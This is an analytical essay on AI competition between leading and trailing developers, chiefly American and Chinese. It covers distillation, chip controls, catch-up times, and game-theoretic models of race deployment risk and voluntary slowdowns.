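Some of what a leading developer knows is hard to write down, such as its experienced researchers' sense of which ideas are worth trying. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies can't easily pass this on. Rivals can acquire it by hiring the researchers, and Arbel and Tokson count poaching among the main ways in which AI advances spread, but nobody has a good estimate of how many months a typical hire is worth. Whether researchers move also depends on the resources available to them. A Shanghai investor warned in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* that Chinese engineers who lose access to chips may change jobs or leave the country.

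Theft has a better-documented history. Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the atomic bomb project, and two of them separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spying, and that spying sped up the work only slightly. Most of the work was producing the nuclear material, which a design doesn't provide. If progress in AI depends mainly on using more chips, stolen ideas should likewise matter less.

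The Western Allies had bought up the world's best uranium ore to keep it from the Soviets. This became less effective after the Soviets stole a bomb design that used plutonium, which they could make from the poor ore they had. A stolen method for training models with fewer chips could weaken chip controls in a similar way.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, would close the gap more abruptly. In the constant-speed illustration, a follower that stole the leader's best model would catch up at once. It would then fall behind again because its own research is slower, and after seven months it would trail by 2.5 points, half the original gap. It would fall behind more slowly if the stolen model helped with its research.

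### The falling cost of catching up

A follower that copied nothing would still reach the leader's current level eventually, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If that requirement halves every six months, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would reach that level after four halvings, or two years.

Sytsma (2026) reports in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, that the researchers Eth and Davidson put the recent rate of software progress at roughly six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* instead treats ten times the computing power as worth one to two years. The think tank IFP, which produced the compute-based estimate of China's lag, has the shortest conversion.

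| Estimate | Time per doubling of computing power | Lead from 16 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | 3.25 months | 13 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 to 7.2 months | 14 to 29 months |
| Eth and Davidson, as reported by Sytsma | 6 months | 24 months |

Part of the disagreement may arise because the six-month figure covers only software, while a follower also buys more chips. If its computing power also doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for his countries, the two trends together give a 16-fold gain in a year. That is close to IFP's figure, though IFP reached it differently.

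These conversions also give a rough idea of what the new chip rules could do. Mint reports that, by IFP's count, China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power through remote access to foreign data centres and another fifth from smuggled chips. Losing both would raise the American advantage from 16 times to about 29 times, if the original figure includes both sources. That is a little less than one doubling, so it would add about three months to the American lead at IFP's rate and five at Eth and Davidson's.

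An individual company could lose much more. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot as saying that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

### What drafting is worth to China

In December 2026 ChinaTalk used these estimates to ask what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

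The lower figure is Epoch's average lag between public models. ChinaTalk gets the higher figure by adding what China gains from American progress, starting from IFP's estimate of 6.5 months for distillation. IFP based that estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1. The writer suspects the true gain is somewhat larger, since drafting includes much more than distillation. Neither figure includes the two months the writer adds for internal models.

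Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gave a similar proportion, telling the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. But the article puts the lag at three to six months, so the gap without distillation would be under a year. The estimates agree only on the share of the gap that distillation closes, and there is little evidence for that share.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers are keeping up by using their chips more efficiently. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with less computing power to find better methods faster. Those with more can run more experiments. Chinese developers have made some famous efficiency gains, but American companies can adopt them too.

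It is also unclear whether the lag would stop growing at 13 or 14 months. IFP reasons that a country with a sixteenth of the computing power stays a fixed time behind, but in Gan's equation, a follower with slower research and no diffusion falls further behind every month. The two predictions would look the same at first, because a lag can grow by at most one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. Going from 6.5 months to 13 would take at least 6.5 months.

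In one of the two slowdowns ChinaTalk considers, developers keep building at full speed but hold finished models longer for safety tests. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap between American and Chinese developers, and perhaps widen it. If distillation and similar techniques gain Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold their models for six more months, Chinese developers go six months without new models to learn from.

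The constant-speed illustration gives the same result. Suppose the leader used to release models immediately but now holds each one for six months, and the follower learns only from released models. After about five months, the follower matches the newest public model, so customers see a tie. But the leader has kept improving its internal model, and its lead by that measure has grown from 5 points to more than 6. In the long run, the follower settles 5 points behind the public model and 12.5 behind the internal one. The illustration overstates the effect, because the follower can also learn about unreleased models through staff moves and theft.

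The other way is to limit what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. This slows the leader itself, and ChinaTalk expects it to shrink the American lead considerably without eliminating it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses less of its lead than one might expect.

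Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, a leader that halves its research computing power slows by about 30%. In the illustration, its lead then shrinks from 5 points to 1.3 over the self-reliant follower and to 3.2 over the dependent one. If the leader instead cuts its research computing power to a quarter, its speed halves and the self-reliant follower catches up in 16 months. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore depends on China relying heavily on drafting and on the cut being moderate.

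### What makes a lead last

In these examples, the leader's speed doesn't depend on how far ahead it is. A lead lasts longer if it makes the leader faster. Sytsma studies this with a model of two economic blocs and three linked gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they deploy it, and the hardware available to run it.

Better technology makes it worthwhile for the leader to use AI more widely. Wider use gives the leader experience that improves the technology and income that pays for hardware, which allows still wider use. Meanwhile, the follower tends to narrow the gap in technology by imitating, the gap in use by adopting AI, and the gap in hardware by investing. The lead lasts if these gaps widen one another faster than the follower narrows them.

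Let $\beta$ be how strongly a deployment gap adds to the technology gap each year, and $\rho$ how strongly a technology gap adds to the deployment gap. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if $\beta \times \rho$ is larger than the product of the two rates at which the gaps fade. If both gaps fade at 20% a year, that product is 0.04. The lead then eventually shrinks by about 5% a year if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.15, and grows by about 5% a year if both are 0.25.

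A shortage of hardware slows the leader's deployment, but Sytsma finds that the follower won't necessarily catch up. A leader that puts enough of its extra income into chips and data centres can expand faster than its rival and learn from the additional use. A lead can also grow without any of these loops if better AI directly speeds up AI research.

Sytsma ran about 4,000 simulations, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges and initial advantages lasting from three months to two years. In about 20% of them the two blocs converged, and the length of the initial advantage hardly changed that share. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of these extreme cases, 96% included technology that improves itself.

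The percentages reflect Sytsma's assumptions and aren't forecasts. He drew the technology gap's annual rate of change from a uniform distribution between a 30% decline and a 50% increase, so in more than 60% of the draws the gap widens on its own by assumption. Nobody has evidence for the strength of the learning loops either, so he drew their strengths from the full range between 0 and 1. He also assumes that AI can replace any human worker and that nobody loses control of it.

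His rates are also hard to reconcile with Gan's. At the fastest rate of fading that Sytsma allows for technology, a gap would halve in a little over two years, compared with six and a half months at Gan's 10.6% a month. The scales differ, because Sytsma measures the technology of a whole economy. But if AI knowledge spreads anywhere near as fast as Gan's figures imply, a lead needs much stronger loops to last. With technology fading at Gan's rate and deployment at 20% a year, the product of $\beta$ and $\rho$ would have to exceed about 0.26 rather than 0.04.

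The cause of a growing lead also affects what a rival can do about it. In further simulations of the extreme cases, once the leader's income reached five times the follower's, the follower restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed the leader's research. The strongest version of this response prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where technology didn't improve itself, but only 12% of cases where it did.

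### Compounding through internal use

A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one before rivals get access. If this speeds up research enough, each generation extends the lead. Anthropic argues that closing the chip and distillation routes now could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, because AI increasingly helps to train new models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such restrictions, and its figure is well above most estimates of the current lag.

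The gain from one generation depends on how much the model speeds up research and how long the leader has it alone. In the constant-speed illustration, a model that speeds up the leader's research by 20% and stays internal for three months adds 0.75 points to the lead, or 18 days of normal progress. A model that doubles research speed and stays internal for six months adds 7.5 points, or six months of normal progress. Diffusion would erode some of this gain, so a short head start compounds only if the speed-up is large.

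A follower can also build on what the leader releases. Suppose the leader uses its sixth model to build a seventh and the seventh to build an eighth, then sells the eighth. The follower can use the eighth to help build its next model without having paid to develop the sixth or seventh. If the eighth model makes both developers' research 20% faster, the gap in the illustration settles at 6 points instead of 5. Since the leader now moves at 1.5 points a month, the lag is still four months. If only the leader has the model, the gap settles at 7.5 points, a lag of five months.

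The leader can try to prevent this by selling a weaker model, limiting how much customers use the best one, or forbidding them to use it to develop rival models. The first two options reduce revenue, and past distillation suggests that the third is hard to enforce. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

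Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies, and think that hardware and electricity will eventually limit progress. A follower would also speed up once its own systems could improve themselves. Their argument is weakest if the leader improves very fast, because a follower that reaches that stage a few months later might then face a much larger gap in capability.

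### How Google and Meta recovered

Google and Meta both fell behind and recovered mainly through their own investment. Google had invented the transformer, but OpenAI was clearly ahead after launching ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. In 2024 it rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, through a licensing deal with his company, Character.AI.

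How long Google took to regain the lead depends on the measure. Experimental versions of its Gemini models briefly topped LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place there by a wide margin in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's launch. Gemini 3 Pro led on many standard tests in November 2025, three years after the launch. Throughout this time, Google had its own chips, huge revenues and an established research staff, which few followers have.

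Meta's recovery was faster but less complete. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. It also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals by offering very high pay. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places Meta ahead of the best Chinese developer but behind Anthropic on a broad index of test results.

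Both companies could hire people who already knew how to build frontier models and buy the computing power those people needed. A Chinese developer that has lost its overseas data centres is much less able to do either, so it would probably need longer than Meta did.

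## Predicting what the leader and the follower deploy

A follower that expects to stay behind for a year must still decide whether to deploy its current system now or keep working on it. The leader faces the same decision while guessing what the follower will do. Stafford and colleagues modeled two rival states to work out both decisions together, and their model is small enough to solve with a spreadsheet.

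### The rules of the race

Each player's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. At the end of every period, a player below level 3 moves up one level with probability α. This probability is the same for both players and doesn't depend on what either does, so a follower can catch up or overtake by luck.

At the start of a period, each player sees both knowledge levels and chooses a capability level to deploy, from 0 (nothing) up to its own knowledge level. A player at level 1 can only deploy fully or wait, so the follower, unlike the leader, cannot deploy partially.

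For a player that hasn't reached level 3, an attempt to deploy has three possible results:

- It causes a disaster, with probability δ₀ for full deployment and δ₁ for partial deployment, where δ₁ is smaller.
- It fails harmlessly and the race goes on, with probability σ₁ for a level-1 system and σ₂ for a level-2 system, where σ₂ is smaller.
- Otherwise, it succeeds and the player wins.

An attempt at level 1 therefore has a 1 − σ₁ chance of ending the race, by victory or by disaster. The paper calls this low-tech performance, though "ending chance" is more descriptive. With the disaster risks held fixed, a higher ending chance means a better chance of winning.

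The player that deploys the more capable system gets the first attempt. If that attempt fails harmlessly, the other player gets its attempt in the same period. When both deploy at the same level, a coin toss decides who goes first. A stronger deployment is more likely to succeed, and because it goes first, it may end the race before the rival makes an attempt.

A player at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can't cause a disaster and it succeeds whenever it gets an attempt. The race therefore ends safely once either player reaches level 3.

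A disaster gives both players −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity.

Stafford and colleagues write a strategy as three numbers, the levels at which a player deploys when it leads, when it lags and when it is tied. The first two apply when one player is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and the third applies when both are at level 2. In the strategy (1, 0, 2), for example, a player deploys partially when it leads, waits when it lags, and deploys fully when it is tied. The same three numbers describe an equilibrium, since the paper considers only equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy.

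### When a follower gambles

Let *L* be the follower's expected loss if it waits. If it makes one attempt at level 1 instead, it loses 1 with probability δ₀, loses nothing if it wins, and with probability σ₁ is back where it started, with an expected loss of *L*. The attempt is worthwhile if its expected loss is smaller than that of waiting:

$$\delta_0 + \sigma_1 L < L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L\,(1-\sigma_1) > \delta_0$$

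The left side of the second inequality is the loss the follower avoids if the attempt ends the race, and the right side is the risk of disaster the follower takes on.

In one of the paper's examples, full deployment has a disaster risk of 0.11 and partial deployment a risk of 0.01. Suppose a level-1 system has an ending chance of 0.13. A follower's attempt then has an 11% chance of causing a disaster that destroys both sides, a 2% chance of winning and an 87% chance of having no effect. The follower therefore gambles only if *L* exceeds 0.11/0.13, or about 0.85, which means waiting must look almost as bad as a certain disaster.

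If the follower catches up, it can deploy the same capability with only a 1% chance of disaster and a 12% chance of winning. It then deploys if *L* exceeds 0.01/0.13, or about 0.08. Catching up makes it much more willing to deploy, but each deployment carries an eleventh of the risk it did before.

This test is a simplification because it treats *L* as a fixed number. *L* depends on what both players will do in every later period, and in the full equilibrium those plans have to be consistent with one another. The leader's behaviour matters most. In the example, learning is slow (α = 0.01). If the leader waits, the follower has about an even chance of catching up before the leader masters the technology, and then about an even chance of winning. The follower's expected loss stays below about 0.77 however much it hates to lose, so it never gambles.

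A leader that deploys partially will probably end the race within a few periods. The follower then has only about a 6% chance of catching up in time, so its expected loss is almost as large as if defeat were certain. In the model, it gambles if enmity is above about 0.86. In this example, a follower becomes desperate only if its rival is already deploying.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

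The same reasoning applies to two tied players that both wait for mastery. Each wins half the time, so *L* is *e*/2, and a partial attempt is worthwhile if *e*(1 − σ₁) is greater than 2δ₁. With an ending chance of 0.13, that happens when enmity exceeds about 0.15. The paper's main result about gaps and ties uses the same product of enmity and ending chance:

- If *e*(1 − σ₁) is at most 2δ₁, nobody deploys before mastery, and neither a gap nor a tie carries any risk.
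- If the product lies between 2δ₁ and a higher threshold, the follower waits, and a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If the product is above the higher threshold, the follower gambles, and a gap is riskier than a tie.

A follower with more enmity will gamble on a worse system. But it will wait if its system is hopeless, however much it fears defeat, and it will also wait if it hardly minds losing, however good its system is.

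The table gives the example's solutions for different levels of enmity and shows how large the differences are. Its last two columns give the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster, starting from a gap or from a tie.

| Enmity | Leader | Follower | Both, once tied | Risk from a gap | Risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Waits | Waits | Wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.18 | Waits | Waits | Deploy partially | 3.6% | 7.2% |
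| 0.18 to 0.86 | Deploys partially | Waits | Deploy partially | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Above 0.86 | Deploys partially | Deploys fully | Deploy partially | 44% | 7.2% |

Over most of the range, the tie is riskier by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, too little to show in the table. Once the follower starts to gamble, the gap becomes six times as risky as the tie. The proposition establishes only which state is riskier, so anyone applying it also needs to work out the size of the difference. In the low-enmity example below, a tie is about twice as risky as a gap for some values.

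Stafford and colleagues prove the result when partial deployment is safe enough, full deployment carries an intermediate risk, and technical progress is either slow enough or fast enough. If full deployment were too risky, even a desperate follower wouldn't choose it, and if it weren't risky enough, tied players would choose it too.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If partial deployment is also dangerous enough, tied players wait for mastery, so a gap is riskier whenever the follower gambles. If full and partial deployment are both quite safe, players deploy fully throughout, but a tie can still be safer when enmity and the ending chance are high, because once the follower catches up, someone is more likely to win or master the technology before a disaster happens.

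The danger from a follower can therefore rise and then fall as the gap closes. Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are level don't want to risk disqualification, but a runner slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win. The researchers suggest that other countries could reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up or the leader get further ahead, although they think reducing enmity may work better.

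### How a safety improvement can raise the risk

Making a technology safer also makes people more willing to use it. This effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the direct benefit. It differs from moral hazard, where people take more risks because someone else will bear the harm.

Stafford and colleagues show the effect in an example with low enmity (0.3). Partial deployment has a 5% disaster risk. Both systems are much more effective than in the previous example, with a 50% chance of ending the race at level 1 and a 95% chance at level 2. Each player has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level. One player starts ahead, and only the disaster risk of full deployment varies.

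When that risk is below about 17%, both players always deploy fully. Between about 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the follower waits, the leader deploys partially, and both deploy fully only if they are tied. Above about 20%, there is an even safer equilibrium in which both wait during the gap and deploy partially if they are tied. Solving the model at one value in each range gives the overall risk of disaster.

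| Disaster risk of each full deployment | Leader | Follower | Both, once tied | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 17% |
| 18% | Deploys partially | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% |
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Deploy partially | 4% |

If researchers cut the risk of full deployment from 22% to 16%, each full deployment becomes safer, but the overall risk more than quadruples from 4%. A larger cut would raise the overall risk less, but even if full deployment became as safe as partial deployment, the overall risk would be a little over 5%. Within the limits of the model, nothing researchers could do to the strongest version alone would bring the overall risk back down to 4%.

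Above the 20% mark, the leader is willing to wait for mastery and accept a greater chance of the follower catching up, because it expects a tie to lead to a milder race rather than one in which both sides deploy fully. The leader's own partial deployment is no riskier above the mark than below it.

With higher enmity, safety improvements are more likely to help. At an enmity of 0.6, players deploy fully until the risk of full deployment reaches about 31%. They would already deploy fully at a risk of 22%, so cutting that risk to 16% lowers the overall risk from about 24% to 17%. The paper also proves that the same pattern can occur in a tie. If the ending chance is intermediate and the risk of partial deployment is low enough, the overall risk rises with the risk of full deployment up to a threshold, then drops and stays constant.

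Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes. If researchers make the weapons somewhat more reliable, governments may decide they are safe enough to use even though a substantial risk remains. The paper suggests that researchers could sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would reduce the risk substantially, or could make a weaker version safer so that states choose it over the stronger one.

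It helps an AI developer to know whether a safety improvement would change what it or its rival releases. If both are already deploying their strongest systems, they have little room to offset the improvement by releasing more powerful ones, so making those systems safer is a clear gain. But a modest improvement could lead both to release their strongest systems if they had been holding them back because of the danger.

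### Why a leader may deploy first

A follower that gambles could defeat the leader, but it could also cause a disaster that hurts both of them. The leader can prevent such a disaster by winning first.

The low-enmity example shows the effect when full deployment has a 16% disaster risk. If the follower waited, the leader's expected loss would be about 0.11 from deploying partially and 0.17 from deploying fully, so it would deploy partially. If the follower gambles, the losses are 0.29 and 0.18, so the leader deploys fully. The leader's system is equally dangerous in both cases, but the leader takes the extra risk when the follower gambles because a full deployment goes first and ends the race 95% of the time, leaving the follower little chance to act.

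Nearly all the risk then comes from the leader. The follower gets an attempt only 5% of the time in the first period, so its system adds less than one percentage point to the overall risk of 17%. But the leader deploys fully because the follower is willing to gamble, which someone looking only at accidents would miss. This is why the overall risk drops so sharply once the follower prefers to wait.

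This doesn't always happen. In the earlier example, where the systems are less effective, the leader sticks with partial deployment even when the follower gambles, because full deployment would raise the risk of disaster by ten percentage points and still fail harmlessly 75% of the time. A leader is more likely to deploy early when its strongest system would probably settle the race. Stafford and colleagues compare this incentive to preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects a worse fight later.

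The atomic bomb has been cited as a case of risk-taking under competition. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be wrong, but the physicists weren't entirely at ease until the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb was one reason the project went ahead, but it can't fully explain the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

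### What happens when the assumptions change

Stafford and colleagues check three variations of their model. In one, a disaster harms only the player that caused it. The paper's results on gaps, ties and safety improvements still hold, because both players still want to win.

In another variation, no level of knowledge is completely safe, so full deployment at level 3 is as risky as at the other levels, though more likely to succeed. This matters for AI because no developer is guaranteed to master the technology. Waiting is less attractive without a safe level to wait for, but the results are largely similar. The variation also allows a gap of two levels. Under conditions like those of the basic model, this larger gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and the ending chance are both high, but it is the safest of the three when either is low.

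The results also hold with more than two players. With three players, having one leader and two followers is safest when enmity or the ending chance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, having two leaders and one follower can be safer than either. An assessor who treats several companies as one leader and one follower could therefore miss the safest arrangement.

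Other assumptions are harder to relax, such as the assumption that research speed is fixed and the same for everyone. A follower that learns from its leader, as Chinese developers do from American ones, should advance faster than the leader does. It would then gain more by waiting than it does in the model, so it would have less reason to gamble. The leader would be more likely to be caught, so it would have more reason to deploy early. An export control that cut off the flow of knowledge could reverse both effects, giving the leader less reason to deploy early and the follower more reason to gamble.

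The model also assumes that research is free. If research became expensive enough, a state might deploy a risky system just to stop paying for it. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, since states usually have other technologies to invest in, and they had difficulty finding a historical case in which research costs became unsustainable.

Of the model's assumptions, the single decisive victory fits AI companies least. A company that releases a successful AI system soon releases another, and if each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, 50 releases would carry a combined chance of about 39%. A follower may also earn good money in second place, which lowers its enmity and gives it less reason to gamble. The model fits a contest that both sides expect to be decisive, such as a race for a military advantage, better than it fits an ordinary product cycle.

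Each player also knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a related race in which players may not know this.

When there are several equilibria, the paper reports the safest one. In the low-enmity example with a full-deployment risk of 18%, the equilibrium in the table has an overall risk of about 9%, but "always deploy fully" is also an equilibrium, with an overall risk of about 19%. Stafford and colleagues find that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate, so that each player holds back only if it expects the other to do so. In such cases, the players' expectations of each other can matter as much as the size of the lead.

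### Followers that give up

A follower in this model never quits, because staying in the race costs nothing. In economists' models of patent races, firms usually pay for research and choose how much to do, so a firm that falls behind can save money by slowing down or quitting.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same pattern in a two-stage race. These results are compatible with the finding that a close race can be safer, because they concern research effort rather than deployment. A tie could lead to the most research while a gap leads to the most reckless deployment. An observer who sees two rivals working frantically therefore can't infer that they are cutting corners on safety.

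Even a tiny lead can make a follower drop out. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and takes about 12 months of work at 5 a month. If two firms stay in the race with nearly even chances, each expects to win about 50 and spend 60, so only one firm can race profitably. After a little more than two months of work, a firm's remaining costs fall below 50. Money already spent no longer matters, so the firm would then expect to profit from continuing, even against a rival. The firm with a head start reaches that point first and won't leave afterwards, while the follower still expects a loss and leaves. Since both can foresee this, the follower quits at the beginning.

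These numbers are invented, but the argument comes from *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues. It works even when discovery is partly a matter of luck and the follower's chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, as long as the follower can never become the favourite. If the research has two stages, the follower may finish the first stage before the leader and jump ahead, so both firms may compete for a while despite the head start. A delay in seeing a rival's progress has a similar effect, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds.

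A leader whose rival has given up can behave as if it were alone. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) find that the eventual winner often does so, and that competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. For a developer of dangerous technology, this would be the best case for a large lead, because the developer could finish its safety work without the risk of a rival overtaking it.

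But falling behind can also lead a follower to invest more. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, models two firms that keep innovating without a finish line, and finds that competition isn't generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, or when it is behind and wants to avoid staying there for good. Stafford and colleagues think a race that one side can end by pulling far enough ahead would look more like Hörner's model than their own. In such a race, they expect the most effort and corner-cutting around the point where the follower is about to give up.

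*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) combines the desperate follower and the discouraged follower in one model. The title refers to the long, unlikely throw that a losing American football team makes in the last seconds. Two players pay to stay in a contest that only the one in front can win. Each can advance at a steady rate or try a risky method that may move it forward or back. If both advance steadily, the follower never catches up, and its payments gain it nothing. The follower therefore always chooses the risky method, even when it is slower on average, and leaves once the gap becomes too large.

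The leader's choice depends on how the risky method compares, on average, with steady work. If it is worse, the leader avoids it. If it is much better, both players use it. In between, the leader works steadily until the follower is close to leaving, then switches to the risky method to force it out. With a large lead, the leader loses little if the risk goes badly, and it is certain to win if the follower leaves. This resembles the early deployment in the previous model, but here the leader's motive is to drive out its rival rather than worry about an accident.

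In Liu's model, the follower stays in the race when further behind if the prize is more valuable or staying in costs less. A trailing government or rich company that values frontier AI highly is therefore likely to take risks for a long time before it drops out. A failed attempt in this model sets back only the player that made it, whereas the follower in Stafford and colleagues' model has to weigh the damage it would suffer from a disaster that also hits its rival. The two models become more alike as enmity approaches 1, because a disaster would then leave the follower little worse off than defeat.

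In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews models firms that choose between ordinary research and a long-shot method he calls a "crazy" innovation technology. Making the crazy technology cheaper increases the follower's effort when the gap is large but reduces it when the gap is small. A cheaper way to catch up makes falling far behind less harmful, so a firm that is only slightly behind has less reason to work hard now.

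Real followers sometimes win in ways these models don't predict. The company Celera Genomics started sequencing the human genome well after the publicly funded Human Genome Project had begun. Doraszelski (2003) describes Celera as the underdog that finished a draft in 2000 and beat the project. In the multistage models of the time, the follower should have given way. In another family of models, past research didn't affect the chance of success, so there was no real lead to overcome. Laboratory experiments offer a more controlled test, and they also cover both effort (Kassab and Xie, 2025, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*) and unsafe choices (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026).

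The prediction also depends on whether danger comes from deploying a system or from developing it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that it comes from development and depends only on the most advanced technology that anyone has built. A follower then adds no danger until it takes the lead, so its desperation can't directly cause a disaster. In their later model, where firms can slow down and speed up again, the more advanced firm still sets the level of risk. Even in that model's cautious equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed, and only the leader has to decide when to pause.

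## Working out whether a leader can afford to slow down

A leader that slows down gives up part of its lead, so it needs to expect something better in return. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out when firms that care only about profit would slow down.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each of the two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no risk of disaster, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm that has reached the threshold can keep developing at speed *g* without risk, which the paper calls pacing.

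If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time. The hazard stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. If the firm pauses, the danger continues until the threshold rises to the level of its existing system.

A firm's profit depends on its own capability $A_i$ and its rival's capability $A_j$:

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

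Here $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate $r$, and a disaster ends profits for both.

The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the firms as the actual, changing hazard does. If $R$ is the value of such a race for each dollar of current profit, then

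$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{R} - (r - \alpha + \beta)$$

When both firms race, their profits grow at rate $\alpha - \beta$. When both pace, profits grow at $g$ times that rate, which reduces each firm's growth rate by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Slowing down alone reduces a firm's growth rate by more, $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. These two reductions are the cutoffs for the effective hazard.

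| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing, because either firm would gain by breaking a permanent agreement to pace |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects the other to do |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Only pacing, because a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does |

### What a leader loses by slowing down alone

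In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1, $r$ is 3 and $g$ is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each dollar of current profit, pacing together is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, and racing together is worth 1/(2 + 0.9), or 0.345. Both firms would be about 16% better off if they paced together, but racing together is still an equilibrium.

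Suppose the leader is at the threshold, 0.10 units of capability ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the leader slows down, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units. The leader's profit stays flat until then, because its own progress raises profit as fast as the rival's progress lowers it. The leader then has to race from a tie. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 in total, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start, so the leader doesn't slow down.

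If the rival instead starts pacing once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.370 under the paper's formula. The leader therefore loses 1.5% by slowing down if the rival keeps racing and gains 7% if the rival joins in. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance of the rival joining in is more than about 17%.

Even when restraint works, the leader loses its lead, because the follower races until it catches up and only then holds back. The follower has a reason to hurry, because waiting becomes less attractive to the leader the longer it has to wait for shared restraint.

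For the same reason, a larger lead can make a firm less willing to slow down. The easiest case to calculate is one where the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as a firm crosses the threshold and then stays constant, with the other parameters unchanged. The paper has no figures for this case, so those below are new calculations from its formulas. A leader at the threshold slows down if it is less than about 0.29 units ahead. With a larger lead, it prefers to race for ever, because it would give up too much profit before the follower caught up and slowed down too. But if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold slows down however far ahead it is.

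This contradicts the intuition that a large lead gives room for caution. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, supports that intuition with a different model. Two teams choose how heavily to use AI, and the team with the larger total of head start and use wins. Each unit of use raises economic growth by 10 percentage points and adds a risk of about 1%. If the loser ends up with 30% less to consume than the winner, a leader with a head start of 3.6 units can choose the level of use that is best for society and still win. With half that head start, the leader has to use much more AI to deter its rival, and the chance of survival falls from about 67% to 25%. Even the best level for society is very risky in this model, because using AI makes people so much richer.

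The two models give different answers because a lead has a different value in each. In Currie's race, only the order of finish matters, so a leader loses nothing by giving up any lead beyond what it needs to finish first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger lead always earns more profit. Currie's model better fits a government competing for one decisive advantage, and Fudenberg and Koh's better fits a company competing for customers.

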